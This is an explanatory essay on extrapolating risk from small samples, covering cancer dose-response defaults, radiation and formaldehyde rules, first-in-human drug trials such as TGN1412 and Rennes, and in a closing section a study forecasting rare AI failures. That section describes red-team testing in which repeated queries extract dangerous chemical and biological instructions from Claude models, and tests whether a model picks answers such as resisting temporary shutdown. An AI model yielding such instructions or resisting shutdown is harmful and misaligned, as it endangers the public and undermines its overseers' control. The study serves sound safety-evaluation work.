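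A serious argument for the straight line is that people already get cancer from other causes. If a chemical adds to a process already under way, a small dose moves them slightly further up a curve they are already on, and almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough stretch. In the three-tumour example, suppose the rats' ordinary diet and metabolism had the same effect as 1 mg/kg of the chemical. The extra risk from 0.001 mg/kg would then be 0.05 in a million, about 2,000 times the best estimate in the table, although the underlying curve is still quadratic. This is well below the upper bound of 2.8 in a million, so the argument supports a straight line but not necessarily such a steep one. The argument fails for chemicals that cause cancer only by first injuring tissue, if low doses do no injury.

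### The default and the burden of proof

The data cannot identify the right curve, so the outcome often depends on which curve a regulator must use until someone shows that another is better. EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) traces the rules back to 1984, when agency scientists began drafting the guidelines that the EPA issued in September 1986. Those guidelines made the linearised multistage model the default. In them, the EPA described the model's result as a plausible upper limit and acknowledged that the true risk could be as low as zero.

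The EPA proposed revised guidelines in 1996 and finished them in 2005. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment quotes the central passage (OEHHA 2026). The EPA extrapolates in a straight line if a chemical reacts with DNA and directly causes mutations, or if people's exposure is already close to doses that trigger early steps towards cancer. It also does so by default when the evidence doesn't establish how the chemical causes cancer. Under the earlier guidelines, assessors started from the default and had to justify departing from it, whereas they now start from the data and can use the default to fill gaps. This change makes it less clear who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

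The US Supreme Court had faced a similar question in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the benzene case. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the clearest evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm, and OSHA had not estimated how many would fall ill at 10 ppm. Its policy was to set the limit for any carcinogen at the lowest level industry could achieve unless a safe level had been proven.

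The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that OSHA first had to show that 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. As a rough guide, he said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes significant. However, the opinion left OSHA free to use cautious assumptions that had reputable scientific support, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection".

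OSHA thus had the burden of proof but could meet it with cautious estimates. In 1987 it reissued the 1 ppm limit, this time supported by numerical risk estimates. It estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a 45-year working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and 1 ppm about 10. Workers had borne the risk of the higher limit in the seven years since the ruling. Justice Marshall's dissent had objected that the decision put the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers the law was meant to protect.

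### Whether caution compounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser object that regulators who choose a cautious value at every step end up with an estimate that nobody would defend as plausible. They point out that multiplying five independent factors, each set at only twice its expected value, gives 32 times the expected risk. Their examples from the EPA start with estimates of exposure, before the choice of dose-response curve. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and it once assumed that new dyes would be in use for 40 years, more than three times their average commercial life. Its "maximum individual risk" was for someone who spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. The agency scaled doses from animals to people by surface area, which raises the estimated risk about 13-fold for mouse data and sixfold for rats. It also counted benign tumours along with malignant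 ones.

Suppose an estimate multiplies the 95th percentiles of three independent factors, each lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and all with the same spread. On the logarithmic scale, each 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its factor's median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the estimate lies 3 × 1.645 = 4.93 single-factor standard deviations above the median of the product. But because the errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 = 1.73 times that of one factor. The estimate is therefore 4.93 / 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median of the combined distribution, at roughly the 99.8th percentile.

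If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, the assessor's figure is 1,000 times the median risk, while the true 95th percentile is 54 times the median. The assessor's figure is the 99.8th percentile, and by the formula in the first section, choosing it treats an underestimate as about 450 times as bad as an overestimate. An assessor who picked a 95% limit at every step may not have intended that ratio.

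The effect is much weaker when one factor is far more uncertain than the others. Suppose one factor's 95th percentile is 1,000 times its median and the other two factors' are each only twice theirs. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles then gives about the 97.5th percentile of the product. Cancer estimates are often closer to this case. Nichols and Zeckhauser call the choice of curve probably the most problematic part of risk assessment, so their long list of smaller exaggerations probably matters less than it seems to, unless they are large or all apply at once.

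Their argument about priorities is harder to answer. If the EPA overstates one chemical's risk twofold and another's tenfold, it may restrict the less dangerous one, and people may switch to the more dangerous one. Using the most sensitive species makes this worse because the bias grows with each extra species tested, so a company that runs more tests can end up with a higher estimated risk for the same chemical.

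When the EPA decided in 1985 to cut lead in petrol, it had been more cautious in estimating the risk from benzene than the risk from lead. Critics warned that removing lead might raise exposure to benzene. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating linearly from workers who had breathed several hundred ppm to outdoor air with a thousandth of that or less. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had seen near existing exposures, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease left out women and non-white men. The inconsistency did not block the rule, because even the cautious estimate for benzene from petrol stations was under four cancers a year, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

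Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the expected value instead, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. They also compare a chemical with a known risk of 1 in 10,000 a year with one that has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who looks only at upper bounds will prefer the first, although the second has half the expected risk. In this case, the public bears the burden of the regulator's caution through extra cancers.

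### Replies, and showing the whole distribution

Adam Finkel, who directed health standards at OSHA, gave the best-known reply. In the Discover article *Who's Exaggerating?*, he argued that Congress may have been wrong to think risk experts overcautious. More broadly, he said that critics had counted the cautious assumptions and ignored the others. For example, regulators have often treated untested chemicals as harmless, and standard cancer estimates made little allowance for unusually susceptible people.

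Using expected values instead of upper bounds also lowers risk estimates less than it appears to. If scientists give the straight line even a 10% chance of being right, the expected risk is at least a tenth of the straight-line estimate, however low the other estimates are. The risk estimates for perchloroethylene span a 35,000-fold range. If that range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, its top is 187 times the median and the mean is 157 times the median. The mean is then at about the 94th percentile, so a regulator who followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice would use nearly the same number as one who insisted on a 95% upper bound. This result depends heavily on the assumed distribution; for example, someone who was 99% sure of a threshold would get a much lower mean.

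The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the dispute in its 1994 report *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. It told the EPA to keep its defaults but to explain the reasons for each and say what evidence would justify departing from it. It also wanted assessors to describe the range of uncertainty, not just report one number. The council's committee couldn't agree on how cautious the defaults should be, and the report included opposing papers, one by Finkel, a committee member.

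In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the council recommended that the EPA replace a default only when an alternative was clearly superior. It also criticised defaults that the agency applied without stating them, such as the assumption that everyone exposed to the same dose has the same risk of cancer. The council suggested assuming instead that a person at the 95th percentile of susceptibility has 25 times the risk of a typical person. If susceptibility follows a lognormal distribution, the average risk across the population is then nearly seven times the typical person's. An estimate intended to be cautious may therefore be less so if it ignores this variation.

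Showing decision-makers the whole distribution would let them choose openly how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted this, and thought that giving policymakers a huge range without probabilities would force them to make scientific judgements they were unqualified to make. But someone still has to assign a probability to each curve, and the animal data provide little basis for doing so. Companies and health advocates will probably disagree about the probabilities as much as they now disagree about the default.

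### Radiation limits since 2025

Regulators also use a straight line for radiation, called the linear no-threshold model. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the model. He also told it to reconsider the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and to consider fixed limits, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

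The commission accepted only part of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) states that in July 2026 it proposed to replace ALARA but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. It also kept the linear model, although the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that the proposal would narrow where the model applies. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule imposed on drivers who already have a speed limit.

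The comparison would be more persuasive if doses at the limits carried little risk. Radiation authorities commonly assume about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. The annual limit for US workers is 0.05 sievert, so under the linear model, a year at the limit would give a worker about a 1 in 400 chance of a fatal cancer. Most workers receive far less, partly because of ALARA. If operators reduced protection after ALARA was removed, they would save money and workers would bear the added risk, even though the commission's estimate of the risk from a given dose had not changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* similarly objects that the commission upheld the science behind ALARA while proposing to drop it. Supporters of the change can reply that, under the linear model, ALARA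 gives operators a reason to keep spending on ever smaller dose reductions, although the word "reasonably" is meant to prevent that.

The comment period closed on 31 August 2026. The American Institute of Physics reported that officials expected final rules in November. The Department of Energy had already removed ALARA from its regulations, which cover its reactors and some that contractors run.

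### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde is a gas that comes off glues, composite wood and many other products. The EPA's final risk evaluation, published in January 2025, relied on a linear estimate of its cancer risk. In December, the agency's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) proposed dropping that estimate and judging inhaled formaldehyde by whether it irritates the eyes and airways. The agency argues that formaldehyde causes cancer by repeatedly damaging tissue, which takes concentrations several times higher than those that cause irritation. If so, a level low enough to prevent irritation would also prevent cancer. The agency's advisory committee on chemicals had largely supported a threshold, and the World Health Organization and Health Canada had reasoned along similar lines.

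The new level is 0.3 ppm. The earlier evaluation started from 0.5 ppm and divided it by a safety factor of 3 for differences among people, giving 0.17 ppm. The draft reduces that factor to 1. The California Attorney General objects that the proposal almost doubles the concentration the EPA considers safe to breathe for short periods. The EPA gives three reasons for dropping the factor: irritation occurs where the gas touches the body, the studies included sensitive volunteers, and one of its review boards thought no factor was necessary.

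The human studies indicate a smaller safety margin than a factor of 1 suggests. One had 41 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 40. OEHHA points out that their sensitivity had been judged by their response to carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. Some of the sensitive volunteers reported irritation at 0.3 ppm with brief peaks of 0.6 ppm. In another study, people reported discomfort at 0.24 ppm after the first two hours, according to the EPA's summary table. OEHHA also cites a survey in which irritation was more common among adults and children exposed to more than about 0.065 ppm. The EPA's reviewers distrusted observational studies of this kind because other pollutants and self-reported symptoms can distort the results. That is a fair objection to using the survey to set a limit, but the discomfort at 0.24 ppm was reported in a controlled experiment.

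On cancer, OEHHA and the EPA disagree mainly about when the evidence is good enough to abandon the default assumption that risk falls in a straight line with dose. OEHHA argues that formaldehyde damages DNA directly, and that disagreement among the EPA's advisers is a reason to keep the straight line, since the 2005 guidelines call for it when the mechanism is not established. It also notes that a National Academies panel, reviewing the earlier assessment, agreed that direct mutation was part of the mechanism. The EPA replies that this panel did not assess the hazard itself or recommend alternative values, whereas the EPA's other advisers examined the studies in detail. The EPA has a good case if the test is whether most of its chemicals committee favours a threshold. It would have a harder time meeting the Research Council's 2009 test, which requires the alternative to be clearly superior.

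Under the draft, the EPA would still regulate formaldehyde, and it still concludes that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk and can cause cancer at high, prolonged exposures. For five uses, however, including recycling and some adhesives, inhalation by workers would no longer count towards the finding of unreasonable risk. If the threshold is wrong, some of the harm would fall on those workers, and it would be hard to trace to formaldehyde because their cancers could have other causes. Comments closed in February 2026, and in September the EPA's public page on the chemical, *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, still described the change as a draft.

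## The first dose of a new drug in humans

In a first-in-human drug trial, investigators extrapolate from animals to people and find out within hours or days whether they were right. They give a small dose to a few people, usually paid healthy volunteers, and raise it from one group to the next. The volunteers get no medical benefit and can be hurt if the dose is too high, while too low a dose mostly delays the sponsor.

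### From an animal's dose to a person's

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) describes a five-step method for setting the first dose in healthy adults. Toxicologists first find the NOAEL in each species they tested, then convert each to a human-equivalent dose, the dose expected to have the same effect in a person. Small animals usually clear drugs faster for their weight, so the method assumes that equivalent doses are proportional to body surface area, not weight. To convert a dose in mg/kg, toxicologists divide it by 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for monkeys or 1.8 for dogs.

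The third step is to choose a species. Without evidence that one species resembles humans most closely, the toxicologists use the one with the lowest human-equivalent dose. They then divide that dose by a safety factor, normally at least 10. Last, they compare the result with the dose at which the drug starts to work in animals, and consider starting lower if the result is higher than that dose.

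If a drug had the same rat NOAEL as the food chemical in the earlier example, 50 mg/kg a day, its human-equivalent dose would be 8.1 mg/kg. The maximum starting dose would be 0.81 mg/kg, or about 48 mg for a 60 kg volunteer. That is surprisingly close to the food chemical's limit of 30 mg a day, given that the drug limit is for a single dose under medical supervision and the food limit is for a lifetime of meals.

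Some of the method's caution comes from how it converts animal doses to human doses. It scales them by body surface area, which it estimates as proportional to body weight to the power 0.67. The FDA acknowledges that later analyses of the original cancer-drug data found a better fit at 0.75, which would reduce the divisor for a 250 g rat from 6.1 to about 3.9. The agency kept 0.67 partly because it gives lower starting doses.

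The safety factor of 10 is a "historically accepted value". The FDA wants a larger one when, for example, harm rises steeply with dose or comes without warning signs, when no drug acting on the same target has been tried in people, or when animals may respond too differently from people to be informative. It gives no numbers for these increases and calls them largely a matter of judgement.

### TGN1412

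TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a receptor on T cells (a type of white blood cell), and activated the cells directly. It did not bind to the CD28 of mice and rats, but similar antibodies against those animals' CD28 mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

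The review article *TGN1412* reports that monkeys given 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks showed no harm, and that TeGenero took that dose as the NOAEL. By the FDA's method, the human-equivalent dose is 50 / 3.1, or about 16 mg/kg, and the maximum starting dose is a tenth of that, 1.6 mg/kg. Read strictly, the FDA guidance would have allowed even more. It exempts large proteins given into a vein from the surface-area conversion, and an antibody of this type is large enough to qualify, so the maximum would have been 50 / 10, or 5 mg/kg.

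The trial, in London on 13 March 2006, started at 0.1 mg/kg, 1/500 of the monkey NOAEL and 1/16 of the lower of the two maximums. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an account by the hospital doctors who treated the volunteers. Six healthy men aged 19 to 34 received the drug and two others received a placebo. Within about an hour and a half, all six had headache, back pain or both. Their T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that cause inflammation. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys.

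All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. One lost fingers and toes, and doctors warned all of them that they might have health problems later, according to NIBSC, the British government laboratory that examined the remaining drug.

### Why the monkeys misled

Investigators first suspected a bad batch. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reported that the laboratory found the drug identical to the material used in the animal tests, and that the UK medicines regulator concluded the drug itself was to blame.

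Another early theory was that the antibody bound less well to the monkeys' CD28 because it differed slightly from the human version. According to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, later work disproved this, and researchers proposed a better explanation in 2010. People have many effector memory T cells, which stay in the tissues after an infection and release inflammatory proteins quickly if it returns. These cells carry CD28 in humans but have lost it in macaques, so the antibody had nothing to bind to on the monkey cells most likely to cause a cytokine storm. *Living in LALA land?* adds that the antibody's other end also had to attach to different immune cells, and that researchers seem to have underestimated its role.

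This is an unusually pure case of model error, because a study with ten times as many monkeys would have found the same NOAEL with more confidence. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) criticizes TeGenero for repeatedly treating the absence of an effect in its experiments as permission to go ahead. The society wanted sponsors to grade separately how well an experiment measures what it is meant to measure and how well its results carry over to people. The overall grade would be the lower of the two, so an excellent monkey study could still count as weak evidence. The society also thought that pesticide regulators handled uncertainty better than drug developers did.

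A larger safety factor would have helped only by luck. TeGenero had already divided the monkey dose by 500, and it could not have determined from the monkey data whether to divide by 5,000 or 50,000 instead. If regulators had responded by making 50,000 the default, trials of ordinary drugs would have had to start at impractically low doses.

An earlier warning came in 1993, when fialuridine, an antiviral drug, caused liver failure in a trial. Five patients died and two needed liver transplants. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that the drug damaged mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, after entering them through a transporter specific to humans. Tests in several animal species had shown no sign of this.

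### Starting from the smallest expected effect

After the London trial, regulators and drug companies turned to a different starting point, the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). This is the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a person, good or bad. Scientists estimate it mainly from how strongly the drug binds to human cells in the laboratory and how those cells react. They then work up from a dose with almost no expected effect, rather than down from the highest dose that seemed harmless (the NOAEL).

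A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes for TGN1412. A 70 kg man given 0.1 mg/kg receives 7 mg. Spread through about 3 litres of blood plasma, that is 2.3 mg per litre, or roughly 15.6 nanomoles per litre for an antibody of this size. The fraction of receptors occupied is

C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. For TGN1412, K was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the first dose would have occupied about 89% of the CD28 receptors it could reach. To occupy only 10%, the dose would have had to be about 0.0013 mg/kg.

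| Dose of TGN1412 | mg/kg | Times below the monkey NOAEL |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey NOAEL | 50 | 1 |
| Human-equivalent dose, by surface area | 16 | 3.1 |
| Maximum starting dose, FDA method | 1.6 | 31 |
| Dose given in London | 0.1 | 500 |
| Dose occupying about 10% of receptors | 0.0013 | about 37,000 |

The 10% target is a convention, and the calculation ignores what happens after the antibody binds. But it uses a measurement on the human receptor that was available before the trial. A Russian company later resumed trials of the antibody at about a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers did not have a cytokine storm.

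However, the choice of human-cell test matters. TGN1412 had little effect when scientists added it to human blood cells in solution. They saw the inflammatory response only when they fixed the antibody to a surface, which they did not think to do until after the trial. A sponsor relying on the test in solution would have set its MABEL too high. The Royal Statistical Society wrote that more laboratory work might have revealed the danger, but that this was not certain.

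The European Medicines Agency (EMA) introduced the MABEL into its guidance in 2007. The current version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. It allows a starting dose based on the MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how uncertain the evidence is, although some accounts describe the MABEL as mandatory for risky biological drugs. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be below the pharmacologically active dose, with an additional safety factor. The sponsor has to state the uncertainty and justify its choice.

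### One volunteer first

The London volunteers received their infusions ten minutes apart. The last of the six men on the drug received his an hour after the first, at about the time the earliest symptoms were appearing. All six had symptoms within 95 minutes of their own infusions. If the investigators had waited two hours after the first man's infusion, they would very probably have seen him fall ill before treating anyone else.

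TeGenero had considered the risk of a cytokine storm and judged it low. Neither the UK regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the ten-minute interval between volunteers' doses, though the committee did ask how the sponsor had arrived at its seemingly high payment to them. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that the government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting before dosing anyone else.

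An example from the Royal Statistical Society helps explain why waiting works. Two researchers, Jones and Smith, both put the chance of a serious reaction at about 0.9% per person. Jones is certain of that figure. Smith thinks the drug is 99% likely to be fairly safe, with a reaction in one person in 1,000, but 1% likely to be very dangerous, with reactions in 80% of people. If the first volunteer reacts, Jones still expects a 0.9% risk for the second, while Smith expects about 71%.

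Suppose each of them runs many trials with six people on the drug and stops as soon as anyone reacts, and suppose reactions appear before the next dose. The expected numbers of people injured per 1,000 trials are:

| Order of dosing | If Jones is right | If Smith is right |
|---|---|---|
| All six together | 54 | 54 |
| One first, then five together | 54 | 22 |
| One at a time | 53 | 16 |

Waiting between the first volunteer's dose and the rest of the group's removes most of Smith's kind of risk, because a mistaken assumption about the drug endangers everyone at once and the first volunteer's reaction is likely to reveal it. Waiting does almost nothing about Jones's kind, which strikes individuals by chance. This precaution works without anyone knowing how large the error in extrapolating from monkeys is, whereas a safety factor has to be at least as large as that error. It delays each group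 by perhaps a day.

The first volunteer still takes the full risk. The EMA now expects each new group to begin with one person on the drug, and perhaps one on placebo, with a review of their results before the rest of the group is dosed. The length of the wait should reflect how the drug behaves and how much is unknown. No practical wait would be long enough to reveal slow harms, such as the liver failure that patients developed after weeks on fialuridine.

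### Rennes and the danger of later doses

In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died in Rennes, France, in a trial of BIA 10-2474. The drug, made by the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, which records a UK regulator's account of the case, notes that other companies had already tested drugs with the same target in people.

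The investigators started cautiously with a single dose of 0.25 mg and worked up to single doses of 100 mg. They gave other groups daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg for ten days. None of the 84 volunteers who took the drug in these groups had a serious reaction. The next group received 50 mg a day. On the fifth day, one of the six volunteers taking the drug in that group fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man died a week later, and several of the others suffered neurological injuries.

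A better starting dose would not have prevented this, since the first volunteers came to no harm. Each increase in dose is a new extrapolation, and in Rennes each was based on a handful of people. If six volunteers take 20 mg a day without a serious reaction, the 95% upper bound on the risk at that dose is still 39%, and the result is not direct evidence about the risk at 50 mg. The investigators had doubled the daily dose at each earlier step but multiplied it by 2.5 at the last, from 20 mg to 50 mg. After five days at 50 mg, each man had taken 250 mg, more than the 200 mg that earlier volunteers had taken over ten days.

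The French regulator's experts also pointed out that much smaller doses already blocked the enzyme almost completely. Testing 50 mg therefore put volunteers at risk but could show little about how well the drug would work. Researchers later found that the drug blocked other enzymes too, which may explain the injuries, though the cause remains uncertain.

The animal studies were less reassuring than those for TGN1412. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* mentions several animal deaths in tests to find the highest tolerable dose, and unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic range. Toxicologists expect some deaths in such tests, so it is hard to say how alarmed the sponsor should have been.

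The Rennes trial prompted the 2017 revision of the European guideline. Sponsors must now set a maximum exposure in advance, which for healthy volunteers should generally stay within the range where the drug is expected to act. They should consider smaller dose increases if blood levels start to rise faster than the dose. When checking whether a group has reached the limit, they must look at the highest exposure in any one person, because an average can hide someone who clears the drug slowly. They must stop dosing after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, a rule that would have spared five men in Rennes their sixth dose.

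### Who bore the harm

The London volunteers had consented and were paid, reportedly about £2,000 each, but the Royal Statistical Society found no sign that they had been explicitly told that three out of four would get the drug. It wanted volunteers to receive the full trial design and a numerical estimate of the risk. Payment is conventionally for time and inconvenience. The society noted that volunteers who knew the risks might demand more for dangerous trials, but took no position on whether that would be good.

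The society also warned against judging a trial only by the risk to each participant. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm and the drug's risk is 1 in 5,000. Adding one placebo volunteer for each person on the drug halves each participant's risk before treatments are assigned. This brings the trial within the limit but doesn't change the expected number of injuries, so an insurer would charge the same premium for both designs. The society therefore proposed that regulators judge a trial by the expected number of serious injuries.

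TeGenero became insolvent within months of the trial. Press reports put its insurance at about £2 million, or roughly £330,000 for each man if they shared it equally, which would not cover much of the cost of lifelong care. The men could still try to sue others involved, but the regulator's finding that the staff followed the approved protocol would have made negligence harder to prove.

Under a no-fault scheme, volunteers only have to show that the trial injured them. British industry guidelines have long asked sponsors to compensate healthy volunteers on that basis. The Royal Statistical Society cited criticism that many consent forms implied such compensation without making it a contractual right, and recommended insuring every volunteer. Insurance matters because an insolvent company's promise to pay is worth little, however little volunteers have to prove. Germany requires insurance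 of at least €500,000 for a participant's death or permanent incapacity. The United States has no general requirement to compensate injured participants, although researchers must tell them whether any compensation is available if the research involves more than minimal risk.

Compulsory insurance makes the sponsor pay some of the cost of a bad extrapolation in advance. Without it, a small company with one drug might have little to lose beyond what it has already invested. If insurers see a proper risk assessment, as the society wanted, a sponsor that staggers its doses should pay a lower premium.

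### When the starting dose is too low

The Royal Statistical Society conceded that researchers could reduce the risk almost to zero by starting with tiny doses and raising them in tiny steps, but said this would add years to the development of each drug. It doubted that the public wanted the delay.

Starting too low harms people more immediately when the first people to take a drug are patients. In 2016, FDA cancer-drug reviewers looked back at antibodies that activate the immune system and found that for 44% of them, the starting dose was at least 100 times lower than doses that patients later received safely. If investigators start 100 times too low, treat three patients at each dose and double it each time, 21 patients will receive less than the target dose. For someone with advanced cancer, a few weeks on an ineffective dose may take away the last chance to try another treatment.

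The same reviewers found that going back to the usual animal-based rules would have produced doses unsafe in people for several of the antibodies. Those rules set the first dose at a tenth of the NOAEL, or a sixth of the highest dose that did not severely harm the animals. For many other drugs, the doses that sponsors actually chose were needlessly low.

*FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* (Matsumoto, 2026), by a group of industry, academic and regulatory scientists, likewise argues that very cautious starting doses have prolonged trials and left patients with too little drug to help them. It proposes choosing between the MABEL, the active dose and the NOAEL with a decision tree and better modelling of how each drug acts. EMA also accepts that a dose far below the active range may be wrong for patients. In the earlier formula, the ratio of U to O is very high for a healthy volunteer, who loses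 nothing from a dose that is too low. For a dying patient the ratio may be close to one, so a cautious upper bound on the drug's risk is no longer obviously the safe choice.

### Replacing the animals

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs. It wants companies to use computer models, human cells, miniature lab-grown organs and safety data from people who have taken the drug in other countries instead. It aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. That December it issued draft guidance that would let makers of many single-target antibodies shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys. Those studies usually support later trials, so the draft leaves much of the evidence for a first dose unchanged.

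TGN1412 is a good argument for the plan, because tests in monkeys were falsely reassuring and a measurement on the human receptor pointed to a far lower dose. But the standard test on human cells also missed the danger, and animals can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. The FDA describes a drug for which rats seemed the most relevant species. Toxicologists based the starting dose on dogs instead, because the dogs had developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in volunteers. A test on human immune cells would not have shown this damage.

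## Forecasting rare AI failures from small tests

AI developers often release a model to millions of people at once after testing it on a few hundred or a few thousand queries. Under the rule of three, which counts each query only as a pass or a fail, even a test with no failures can't rule out many failures at that scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one.

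### Measuring near misses

A language model's output is partly random, so a query it has refused thousands of times may still get a harmful answer on the next try. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, and that highest p is likely to rise as people send more queries.

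Each test query gets a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. At the high end, the method assumes that the fraction S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The developer fits this line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the one-in-1,000 level and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 level.

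To forecast the worst of n queries, the developer needs Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with log n − b, apparently a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with a plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives the forecast, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

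If the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.0001, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend continues, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
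| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The formula as printed gives a forecast of 99.6% for 100,000 queries. It also gives 99% for the 1,000 queries already measured at 0.01%, so anyone using it would soon notice the mistake.

These figures are for the single worst query, but small chances on many other queries add up. If the line in the example described every query, 100,000 queries would have about a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, and a million would have nearly a three-in-four chance. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where someone could almost certainly extract harmful information by asking enough times, even when no single query worked reliably.

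Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three distributions, and the line matches one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the line partly by analogy with how regularly AI models improve with more training. That analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line is correct.

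### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each, all meant to extract instructions. Measuring p by asking each query repeatedly would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

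The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was below two percentage points. An error of that size is reassuring for a single query, but much less so for a model that answers billions of them.

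A smaller experiment used actual harmful answers instead of a fixed sentence. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times, and the average error fell to about 1.5-fold. The cases that matter most to a developer are those where no test query had more than a 50% chance of a harmful answer but some query in the larger set did. The forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases and would have falsely reassured the developer in the rest.

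They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. For this test they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), writing about 100,000 versions. The forecasts were more accurate than those for dangerous substances, with an average error of around 15%, but multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do in practice.

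### Should half the forecasts be too low?

In the experiments on dangerous substances, the forecast was lower than the actual worst-query risk 34% of the time. A log-normal forecast used for comparison, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates mostly from ordinary queries, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues recognise that underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers a false sense of security, but they count both methods as biased, since an unbiased one would be too low half the time.

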